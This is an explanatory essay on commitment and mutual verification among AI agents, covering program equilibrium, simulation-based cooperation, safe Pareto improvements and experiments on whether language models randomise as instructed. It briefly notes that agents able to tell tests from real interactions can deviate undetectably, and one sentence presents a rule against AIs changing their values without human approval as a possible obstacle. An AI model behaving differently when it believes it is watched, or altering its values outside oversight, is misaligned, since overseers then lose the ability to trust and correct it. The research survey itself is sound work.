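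As Mattsson and colleagues point out, the AI could restore the outcome that would occur without it by committing in advance to an uninformative policy. If messages are public, totals are enough to check that it stays silent. An AI with no disclosures on its record has been silent in every case, so it cannot have swapped messages between cases while keeping the totals the same, and a single disclosure would change the totals. Whether the risk of detection deters the AI depends on what it maximises. In the second game, one disclosure raises the defender's payoff by 1, but if attackers then stop believing that the AI will stay silent, the defender loses 5.5 per case on average from then on. An AI that takes later cases into account would stay silent, but one that does its best for the defender in each case separately would disclose. In the first game, the attacker cannot see the messages, so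 it has no totals to check.

### Pairing messages with the facts

For most other policies, an observer needs to know which messages went with which facts. In the used-car example, the observer is missing only the share of good cars among those that passed. That share is 50% under the promised policy and 0% after the exchange, so buyers who compare their experiences after a few months of driving would soon notice the difference. They don't need data on the cars that failed, because the share of good cars in the whole stock is known.

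This comparison of messages with outcomes is a calibration test, which checks whether events that a forecaster calls 50% likely happen half the time. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that a receiver who applies this test to a long series of forecasts can produce the same result as full commitment. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) describes calibration as a weaker and more realistic form of commitment, since the receiver only has to trust the stated probabilities and doesn't need to know the policy behind them. It also finds that a receiver can sometimes do better by tolerating a small calibration error than by allowing none. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the receiver learns the true state after each decision and gradually infers the policy.

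All of this takes time, and early buyers bear the risk. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, suppose instead that a trusted certifier publishes a sample before any real decisions. Each entry pairs a recommendation with the true facts. In their model a platform follows an installed policy π with probability ρ and otherwise recommends whatever suits it, which they write as σ. Users cannot tell which has happened. If facts ω occur with probability μ(ω), the sample reveals how often they occur together with message *m*:

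*x*(ω, *m*) = μ(ω) [ρ π(*m* | ω) + (1 − ρ) σ(*m* | ω)].

Overall frequencies are all a user needs to choose a best response today, but they don't separate π from σ. Suppose a platform follows its policy 70% of the time, chooses freely the rest of the time, and passes 40% of bad cars overall. The policy might pass 1/7 of bad cars and the free platform all of them, or the policy might pass 4/7 and the free platform none. No sample of overall outcomes, however large, can distinguish these two platforms, although they have different aims and would behave very differently if they were free more often.

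Buyers can also learn from a sample how free the platform is, but the sample doesn't reduce that freedom. When the used-car seller is free, it passes every car, because it always earns more by selling. If it is free in more than 3/7 of cases, more than 3/7 of the bad cars pass, and an accurate sample only confirms that buyers should not buy.

The number of pairs buyers need depends on their margin, which is how much they gain by following the advice. Zhang and Li simulate a platform that is known to recommend the right one of two actions either 85% or 35% of the time. For the 85% type, their bound implies that 36 certified pairs give at least a 95% chance of establishing that the advice is worth following. Their more general bound, which doesn't need a list of candidate types, requires 332 pairs. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin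 quadruples it.

The used-car seller's best policy leaves a margin of zero, so no sample would be large enough. The seller can create a margin by passing 2/7 of the bad cars instead of 3/7. Then 60% of the cars that pass are good, and the seller's payoff falls from 1.2 to 1. The general bound then requires about 4,060 certified cars, but it is very cautious. By a normal approximation, about 130 cars give a buyer who simply goes by the sample a 95% chance of judging a "pass" correctly.

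The certifier has to be honest, the seller must not be able to influence the sample, and the policy has to stay the same afterwards. Zhang and Li assume all three, but the supplier of an AI agent can violate the third by swapping the model. Even if all three hold, a finite sample can miss a message that the policy rarely sends.

Publishing every outcome also has a drawback when the sender's only motive for honesty is its reputation. In *Persuasion for the long run*, James Best and Daniel Quigley find that if the whole record of past accuracy is public, persuasion often requires receivers to punish the sender in ways that hurt both sides, even when they monitor accuracy perfectly. The used-car policy suggests why. It passes some bad cars by design, and the seller profits from each one. To keep the seller from passing too many, buyers would have to hold back from buying for a while after every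 bad car, even those the policy allowed. Best and Quigley find that coarse summary statistics, like those many websites publish, can support the same persuasion without these losses. So a seller may do better to publish the share of good cars in each thousand passed than to publish the outcome for every car.

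## When both sides can condition on each other

So far, one side has had a distribution and the other has responded to it. But the buyer may use an AI agent too, and the supplier can test that agent just as the buyer tests the supplier's. If each agent's distribution depends on the other's, neither agent is clearly the leader, and the two distributions may be defined circularly.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent can either give the other 3 (cooperate) or keep 1 for itself (defect):

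| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns an agent 1 more whatever the other does, so agents that know nothing about each other both defect and earn 1. If each agent instead copies the other's probability of cooperating, the two rules are *p*₁ = *p*₂ and *p*₂ = *p*₁, which hold whenever the probabilities are equal. When both cooperate with probability *p*, each earns 1 + 2*p*, so the rules allow any payoff from 1 to 3. Running the programs doesn't determine *p* either, because the first agent has to run the second to find its probability, and the second has to run the first, so neither ever finishes.

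Some pairs of rules have no solution. Suppose the first agent still copies, while the second always cooperates if *p*₁ is below one half and always defects otherwise. If the second cooperates, the first copies it, and the second's rule then requires it to defect, but if it defects, the first copies that, and the rule requires it to cooperate. Best responses often jump like this, as the follower's does in the example game when the probability of D passes one half.

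The circularity disappears if only one side conditions on the other. In episode 49 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Caspar Oesterheld points out that a player who goes first can submit a program that runs the other player's program and copies its action. The other player then does best to submit a program that cooperates. This is an ordinary leadership game in which the leader commits to a reaction instead of a distribution.

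### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a model of mutual conditioning in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

The simplest cooperative program in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 3. If one player switches to different code, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. The program avoids the circularity of each side having to predict the other because it only compares the text of the two programs.

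*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's main theorem. Players can sustain any payoffs reachable with independent mixed strategies, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. One program could therefore always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives them 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. The first player accepts this because any change to its program would trigger defection. The other's cooperation rate could fall as low as one third, at which point the first player would get 1, the same as under mutual defection. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't determine how much each player gets.

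Comparing code is also fragile, since an extra space is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. In a 2013 tournament for programs of this general kind, analysing the opponent's code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026).

One remedy is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Andrew Critch later showed that this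 still works when the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

The outcome depends on what such a program tries to prove. If both programs cooperate unless they find a proof that the other defects, the same argument with the labels swapped makes both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the mixed case in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, showing that the program that requires proof of cooperation defects while the other cooperates. The two must take opposite actions because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and the program that requires proof of cooperation never cooperates with a defector.

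Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find in practice, however, and most AI agents run on one.

### Breaking the circle with a little randomness

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε it simply cooperates. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's play against this same program and copies the result. With ε = 5%, a run might go like this:

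1. Agent A draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.62. This is above 0.05, so it simulates agent B.
2. The simulated B draws 0.31, so it simulates A.
3. This simulated A draws 0.02, which is below 0.05, so it cooperates without simulating anyone.
4. The simulated B copies that and cooperates, and so does the real A.

The real B runs its own chain, which ends the same way. Chains average 19 simulations, and fewer than 1% reach 100.

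The change looks tiny, but it leaves only one solution. The rules are now

*p*₁ = ε + (1 − ε)*p*₂ and *p*₂ = ε + (1 − ε)*p*₁.

Each agent's probability of defecting is therefore (1 − ε) times the other's, which is possible only if both probabilities are zero.

To see that neither player wants to switch, suppose one of them submits an agent that cooperates with probability *q*. Oesterheld's program cooperates with it with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, so the agent earns

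(1 − *q*) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

This rises with *q* whenever ε is below two thirds. At ε = 5%, an agent that always defects earns 1.15 and one that always cooperates earns 3.

The program draws one action from its opponent's output distribution and copies it, which reproduces the distribution almost exactly without estimating it. The way the opponent's code is written makes no difference, so extra spaces do no harm. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the players meet only once, and the program copies a simulated move.

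### More players, and the need for shared randomness

With three players, the program may never finish. If each copy simulates both of the others, new simulations can start faster than existing ones end. At ε = 10%, the program has only a one in nine chance of finishing.

Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program first set the depth of its simulations. It reads down a list of random numbers until it finds one below ε. If the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.77, 0.02 and ε is 5%, the program is at step 3. It simulates every player at steps 0, 1 and 2 by giving them the same list with its first few entries removed. Programs at step 0 act immediately, so the simulations end. The program can then respond to a simulated history of three rounds, which shows who defected first. It must store the results of earlier simulations, though, because repeating them would make the expected running time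 infinite when ε is small.

If all the programs read the same random list, this method can achieve almost everything that Tennenholtz's can. Cooper and colleagues prove that the players can sustain any feasible payoffs in which each player gets strictly more than its guaranteed minimum. The players can also coordinate their random choices, for example by randomly choosing who gets the better share.

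If each program has its own private list, the programs can no longer reach some of these outcomes. In one of the paper's games, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. The other two could deter a defector if they always hired lawyers at the right moment.

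Suppose, however, that one pirate defects with probability 3/4 and ties its choice to a number so far down the list that it stays the same throughout another pirate's simulations. Each of the others then sees it defect in all of its simulations, with probability 3/4, or in none of them. Because the lists are private, what they see is unrelated to whether it really defects. Both of the others hire lawyers with probability 9/16, in which case the deviating pirate gets 9. Otherwise it gets 13 on average, so its average payoff overall is 10.75. If the others punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, it gets about 10.66. Either is better than the 10 it gets by cooperating.

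Cooper and colleagues prove that no set of programs that rely only on simulation can sustain full cooperation among these pirates without shared randomness. This difficulty disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. A punishment then lowers the deviator's payoff by the same amount whether the deviator cooperated or defected on that occasion, so its timing doesn't matter.

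Another example shows how many simulations a promise may need. Player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2, which doubles them to 6. Player 2 can then return 4 or keep everything. Suppose player 1's program sends the money only if a simulation of player 2 returns it. If player 2 keeps everything with probability *g*, it earns

(1 − *g*)(2 + 4*g*),

which peaks at 2.25 when *g* is 25%, so a little cheating pays. If player 1 requires two independent simulations to return the money, player 2 earns (1 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*), which is highest at *g* = 0. Two simulations are exactly enough to make honesty the best policy.

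### What behaviour reveals and what needs the code

Simulation uses only the opponent's behaviour, but Duclaux and colleagues give a condition under which what the players can see of each other makes no difference. A player has an undetectable deviation from a program if another program looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player wants in the real game. If both players have such a deviation for every program they might submit, deterministic programs can sustain only the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

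Duclaux and colleagues point out that ordinary tests leave room for such deviations whenever the agent can tell a test from the real interaction. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem in theory because it runs the opponent against the same program the opponent will actually face.

A record of past play covers only the situations that arose. In a market full of cooperators, an agent that always cooperates therefore leaves the same record as one that cooperates only with cooperators. A newcomer could tell them apart only by seeing how each responds to defection.

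A player with access to the other players' programs can compare programs and prove things about them, so Tennenholtz's method can make even the three pirates cooperate without shared randomness. The player can also choose the random numbers that a simulated opponent receives, which the method for three or more players requires. A buyer who can only query a hosted model can't choose those numbers. In all these cases, the player needs some assurance that the program it examined is the one that will act.

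Full access isn't always necessary. In work from 2023, Oesterheld and others had agents observe a single number that measures how different their policies are, and this was enough to support the same cooperative outcomes as full access. An agent that makes its policy more selfish than its counterpart's also makes the two less alike, and the counterpart can punish the difference without knowing anything else. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged in an evolutionary process.

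### Disclosing a secret only to a program that won't misuse it

Agents may also fail to agree because one of them knows something the other doesn't. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) uses the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 either accepts or fights.

Suppose the territory is worth 1, fighting costs each side 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that the army is strong, so it offers 0.1 of the territory. A weak country 2 accepts, but a strong one expects 0.7 from war, so it fights, which leaves country 1 with an expected 0.1. Both would do better than this if country 2 took 0.8 and country 1 kept 0.2, but country 1 won't offer that without evidence that the army is strong.

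Country 2 could let inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could exploit in a sneak attack. If the attack would lower country 2's payoff by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5, country 2 would be worse off than in a war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

If both countries act through programs that can read each other, country 2's program can reveal its private information only to a program that will offer 0.8 and won't attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such conditional disclosure can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum, given what it privately knows. Earlier results also required that no player could gain by pretending to have different private information, which can rule out every efficient outcome. Verifiable disclosure makes this requirement unnecessary. If a player deviates, the others punish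 it by sharing their private information with each other but not with the deviator.

The programs that implement this extend Oesterheld's and reach an approximate equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating. They depend on information that the other side can verify. A supplier could use such a program to reveal its lowest acceptable price to any buyer whose agent is committed to splitting the difference, but only if that price is written somewhere the buyer's agent can check.

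### Language models as readers of policies

One neural network cannot usefully take another's billions of weights as input. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by representing policies as source code. OpenAI's o4-mini reads the opponent's code and writes a policy in response, then revises it using the scores from trial games and any error messages. The two players take turns doing this.

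In three small coordination games, the players found the best joint outcome almost immediately. In a harder task, where two agents had to reach the same place on a grid to collect food, performance varied widely and fell in the later stages. The procedure then returned the best pair of policies it had found.

Both players wanted the same thing in all of these games, so the experiments don't show whether reading code helps when interests conflict. The finished policies also don't read the opponent's code. Each is a response to an earlier version of the other, which avoids circular dependence but rules out the conditional promises that make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

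*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) comes closer to Tennenholtz's model. Language models submit programs that receive each other's code before choosing an action, and some include elaborate routines for analysing the opponent. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. Two players who describe conditional cooperation in different words can therefore still recognise each other, but each has to trust the language model to interpret both strategies as intended.

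### Refusing unfair offers at random

However agents learn to predict each other, they still have to divide the gains. In the ultimatum game, the simplest case, a proposer offers a responder part of 10 dollars, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder that always maximizes its own payoff accepts any offer above zero, so a proposer who can only offer whole dollars offers 1 and keeps 9.

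A responder known to reject every offer below 5 out of 10 would get 5, but it would get nothing from a proposer who offered 4 by mistake or had a slightly different view of what was fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested rejecting low offers just often enough to make them worse for the proposer than an even split. A proposer who offers 4 keeps 6 if the responder accepts, so if the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer expects just under 5. For an offer of *x* below 5, the probability of acceptance must be below 5/(10 − *x*).

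| Offer | Highest probability of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Responder's cost of sometimes refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.3% | 5 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 71.4% | 5 | 2.14 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

At exactly these probabilities the proposer is indifferent, so the responder needs a margin, just as a leader near a tie does. Accepting an offer of 4 only 80% of the time lowers the proposer's expected payoff to 4.80 and the responder's to 3.20. The margin also reduces the risk from sampling error but doesn't eliminate it. A proposer that makes 100 test offers of 4 to this responder still has about a one in five chance of seeing more than 83 acceptances and wrongly concluding that low offers are worthwhile.

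The responder pays these costs only when it receives a low offer. If the proposer knows the rule and wants as much money as possible, it offers 5. The responder is therefore the leader, and its output distribution is the commitment. As usual, the commitment is hard to keep, because once the responder has received an offer of 4, accepting pays more than refusing.

Each refusal also destroys the whole 10 dollars. The rule loses an average of 1.67 dollars at an offer of 4 and 4.44 dollars at an offer of 1. This loss is worthwhile only if the rule changes what proposers do. A proposer that has already locked in an offer of 4, or never learned the responder's rule, won't change its offer. The usual reply is that the responder should refuse just as often in such cases, because otherwise proposers would have a reason to lock in low offers early or avoid learning the rule. That argument is good for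 an agent that expects many more proposers, but weak for one that will play only once and whose policy nobody else will see.

Disagreement about fairness is harder to deal with. If the responder thinks its fair share is 6, it wants to keep the proposer's expected payoff at or below 4, so it accepts an offer of 4 at most two thirds of the time. A proposer who sincerely thinks 4 is fair then loses at least a third of its deals. Smaller disagreements lose fewer deals. If the responder thinks 5.50 is fair and receives 5, it can still accept 90% of the time. But the rule doesn't stop an agent from adopting an idea of fairness that benefits it. A responder that can convince proposers that it regards 9 as its fair share will get 9, so an agent that used the theory of optimal commitment would try to convince them.

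The same calculation applies to threats, where the loss from resisting depends on how much carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener. Suppose two drivers head straight for each other. If they crash, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains nor loses. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can keep that commitment from doing better than the coin toss by swerving at most about 97% of the time. At that rate, the second driver loses about 3.8 on average, compared with 1 for always swerving.

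Extortion is much more expensive to deter. Suppose an extorter demands 10 and, if it doesn't get the money, spends 1 to cause 50 of damage. To keep the extorter from expecting a profit, the target can pay at most one time in eleven. If the extorter makes the threat anyway, the target loses about 46 on average, instead of the 10 it would lose by paying. If the extorter can carry out the threat for free, the target must never pay.

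### When everyone can commit

The ability to make binding commitments makes extortion more effective and can also produce conflict that nobody wants. In a research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either discovers that the other has too.

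Suppose two AIs split 100 equally if neither locks in a demand. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other settles for 40. If both do, they fight and each ends up with 10. Let *h* be the chance that the other AI has already locked in a demand without being seen. An AI that locks in expects 60 − 50*h*, and one that waits expects 50 − 10*h*, so locking in is better whenever *h* is below 25%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each AI locks in a quarter of the time, they fight in about 6% of cases, and each expects 47.5, which is less than the 50 each would get if neither could commit.

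The result is a race to commit first. An agent that stops to study its counterpart gives it time to commit to a demand, so both are under pressure to commit before they know which demands are compatible. An agent could protect itself by making its commitment lapse if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible one. But if others know that a demand will lapse, they can make high demands of their own, so the agent may keep its commitment unconditional.

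Agents that can read each other's code can still fail to coordinate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 gives the players 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives each 1. If they choose different slots, both get nothing. Each player expects the other to submit a program that yields to a firm demand, so each submits one that always insists on its own favourite slot, and both get nothing. The programs can read each other perfectly, but neither is written to use what it reads. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't rule out this outcome, because it assumes that the players have found an equilibrium, and these players have not.

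### Making conflict cheaper without changing who wins

Agents that can't agree on what is fair may still want their disagreements to do less harm. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to achieve this. A Pareto improvement leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if that holds no matter how the agents would have bargained without it. For example, two countries might agree to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if talks fail.

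Programs can do this by renegotiating. Each program has a default strategy and works out what outcome the two defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. In the scheduling game, both could propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, which would give each player 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player is at least as well off with a renegotiating program as with its default alone, provided the player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The players must still agree on which improvement to make, and they can end up in the same dispute over that choice. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other program's set. Under a further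 assumption about punishment, players then have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each player the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome.

In the scheduling game this guarantee is 1, and the theory doesn't establish a higher one. If the players are dividing a resource that could go entirely to either of them, the guarantee is the value of getting none of it. This is still useful when a conflict would leave both worse off than that, as a war might.

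Another approach is to replace the game. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), players first write down symbolic moves and have committed to real actions and payments that depend on what they wrote. One example is a game of Chicken, the drivers' game with different payoffs:

| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the replacement game |
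|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Only player 1 dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

Player 1's new payoff is always 0.8 times the old one plus 1.2, and player 2's payoffs are unchanged. Each player therefore ranks every gamble as before and has no reason to play differently, but player 1 does better in three of the four cases. The players can make this improvement without agreeing on who would have backed down. For example, they produce the payoffs 2 and 5 by taking the actions with payoffs 6 and 1, and player 1 then transfers 4 to player 2.

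Both players can benefit by bringing in an outsider. Suppose player 1 gets 5 instead of 6 when it alone dares, so that the players' payoffs total −18 in a crash and 6 in every other outcome. The players commit never to crash in reality. If both write "dare", they take actions with a total payoff of 6 and make payments that leave each with −9. The remaining 24 goes to the outsider who bought the right to it. In the mixed equilibrium each player dares with probability 1/6, so both dare with probability 1/36 and the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players can share the price. Sauerberg and Oesterheld require that the buyer cannot influence the game, that the players make no other commitments before the sale, and that the price remains hidden until they have played.

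All of this depends on the players treating the replacement game like the original. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes that games with the same strategic structure lead to corresponding outcomes, once the players have set aside actions that are always worse than some alternative. This assumption is plausible for ideal players but doubtful for current language models, because a replacement game renames every action, and Foster found that a model's choice can depend on the labels.

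Allowing payments makes safe improvements possible in many more games, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in simulations with 50,000 random games of each size. But payments also tend to make it harder to choose between improvements, because every payment that helps one player could have gone to the other.

Moral hazard is a more basic worry, because agents who know that a failed negotiation will lead only to a simulated war may demand more than they otherwise would. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which has done much of the work on these methods, treats this as an open problem. An agent could promise to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the scheme. But it might demand 60% in both cases when it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the counterpart would refuse. The group hasn't settled whether a sensible counterpart would compare the 60%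 it faces if it takes part with the 60% it faces if it refuses, or with the 50%.

It also raises doubts about the proofs. Agents that refuse to take part might bargain harder against those known to accept improvements, which would violate the assumption about punishment. The published procedure also offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The group expects a conditional offer to fix this but has not yet confirmed it. Separately, Oesterheld has pointed out that even if a scheme is better for everyone than the default strategies, that doesn't explain why agents would choose it over some third strategy.

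Timing is another difficulty, particularly for surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something harmless, such as the fate of some worthless tokens, in addition to what it really values. An extorter can then threaten the tokens instead. The agent must be as likely to give in to this threat as to the original one, so that the extorter loses nothing by switching. If the extorter carries out the threat, no real harm follows. This arguably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, because an agent that set its demands after adopting the goal would take threats to the tokens into account. A hasty commitment could therefore prevent an agent from using a surrogate goal. A well-meant safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval could also prevent this in an emergency when there is nobody left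 to ask.

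## How language models randomise and keep announced plans

Prompting a current language model to randomise at a chosen rate usually fails. If a supplier instructs its agent to refuse 70% of low offers, the agent is likely to refuse all of them. The theory of commitment, however, treats an agent's output distribution as something its operator can choose.

### Computing a mixture and then ignoring it

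In November 2026, Foster tested six models on a lopsided version of matching pennies. Three had open weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Here the row player is the one who wants a match. The prizes, with the row player's first, are multiples of a base amount of $10, $100 or $1,000:

| | Left | Right |
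|---|---|---|
| **Top** | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The multiplier *k* is 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, each player randomises to keep the other indifferent between moves. The column player's prizes don't depend on *k*, so the row player should play Top half the time whatever the value of *k*. The column player should play Left with probability 1/*k*.

Raising *k* therefore separates players who follow the equilibrium from players who choose the option with their own biggest prize. When the six models reasoned before answering as row player with *k* = 8, they all favoured the biggest prize, choosing Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of people also chose Top. A column player who expects Top plays Right and earns 2, a third more than the 1.5 it gets in equilibrium.

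The models' reasoning often contained the correct mixture. Foster read 68 replies from games where *k* was 4 or 8. In all 16 from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Haiku as column player, the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

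Foster's prompt describes a single round against a stranger, and picking one action isn't a mistake in that game. If the stranger plays the equilibrium mixture, both actions earn the same. The prompt doesn't mention that an opponent might be able to run the same model a hundred times beforehand. In that case, the habit of picking one action hurts the model because the opponent can predict its choice.

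### When the prompt states the probabilities

Foster's other task involves no strategy. The prompt names two letters and tells the model to choose one with a stated probability that ranges from 1% to 99%. With reasoning on, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time the odds were unequal. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

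Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows how many percentage points each model's choice frequencies were from the correct ones.

| Model | Stated odds, no tool | Stated odds, with tool | Matching pennies, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
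| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

The errors in the first column are about as large as a pure strategy would produce. A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split evenly when the odds were even, would be off by 15.4 points on average. Most of the remaining error comes from the even case, where Luna, for example, chose the letter named in the instruction 84% of the time.

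Qwen3.8 matched the stated odds less closely when it reasoned first, with an average error of 18.4 points, compared with 9.1 when it answered immediately. A higher temperature made its immediate answers less extreme but didn't bring them to the stated odds.

With the tool, the errors on stated odds are about as large as chance alone would produce. Even an agent that followed the odds exactly would show an error of about 2.5 points in the smaller samples from the commercial models and 1.3 in the larger ones.

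### The same failure in earlier models

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) had found this behaviour in eight earlier models by raising the requested probability in small steps. If the prompt asked for "1" with probability 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time, and just above 50% they switched to "1". Setting Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum made almost no difference. The model also favoured certain words. When asked for "sun" and "moon" with equal probability, it strongly favoured "sun", but when asked for "sun" with probability 49%, it never chose it, even when the prompt listed it first.

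Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it gave the right numbers when asked to describe the distribution. For some requests, its probability for the leading answer was so high that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2. An agent's correct statement of its own mixed strategy is therefore poor evidence that it will play it.

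Yang and Zhang suspect that models become worse at randomising because of reinforcement learning on questions with one right answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues found the same decline in a Mistral model that, by its public description, had only supervised fine-tuning. They also tested OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of training. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the average distance between its outputs and the requested distribution was 0.24 before any instruction training and rose at each of three later stages, to 0.44. The untuned models weren't reliable either, so instruction training seems to worsen an existing weakness. Most of these tests used older models, but Foster found the same problem in newer ones.

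*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that samples from larger models sometimes match the requested distribution more closely than samples from a true random generator. But a closer match than chance would produce is a sign that the model is filling quotas. Jang and colleagues also got accurate results when GPT-4o wrote a whole list of examples in one reply. A model can balance its answers when it sees the earlier ones, but an agent that handles each negotiation in a fresh conversation has no earlier answers to look at.

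### Sequences that balance too well

Balancing against earlier choices can also make a model's next choice easier to predict. In another of Foster's treatments, the models made ten decisions in a row and could see their earlier choices. With even odds, five of the six moved to an overall share between 49% and 55%, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would give about 12 such sequences. When told to choose a letter a third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences.

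Yang and Zhang saw similar corrections within a single reply. When they asked for two independent answers, the first followed the usual all-or-nothing pattern, and the second seemed to compensate for it.

An opponent can exploit a regular pattern of moves even when the overall frequencies are perfect. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play ordinary matching pennies for 50 rounds. The larger models came very close to the equilibrium frequencies by alternating between the two moves. In some runs at temperature 0, one player won every round although both players' frequencies looked ideal, and the loser never adapted. A counterpart that sees the agent's past moves in order can therefore predict its next move much better than one that sees only the totals. An operator that wants independent draws should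 keep the agent's past choices out of its prompt or make the draw outside the model.

### Whether the model uses the random numbers

A random-number tool makes the draw random, but the model still decides when to use it. When given the odds, all six models used the tool almost every time. In matching pennies, Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions at *k* = 2, where neither action had a bigger prize, but in 7% at the higher values of *k*. Gemini's use fell from 100% at *k* = 2 to 38% at *k* = 8. Both models used the tool less when one action offered a larger prize, which is also when a committed leader is most tempted to deviate.

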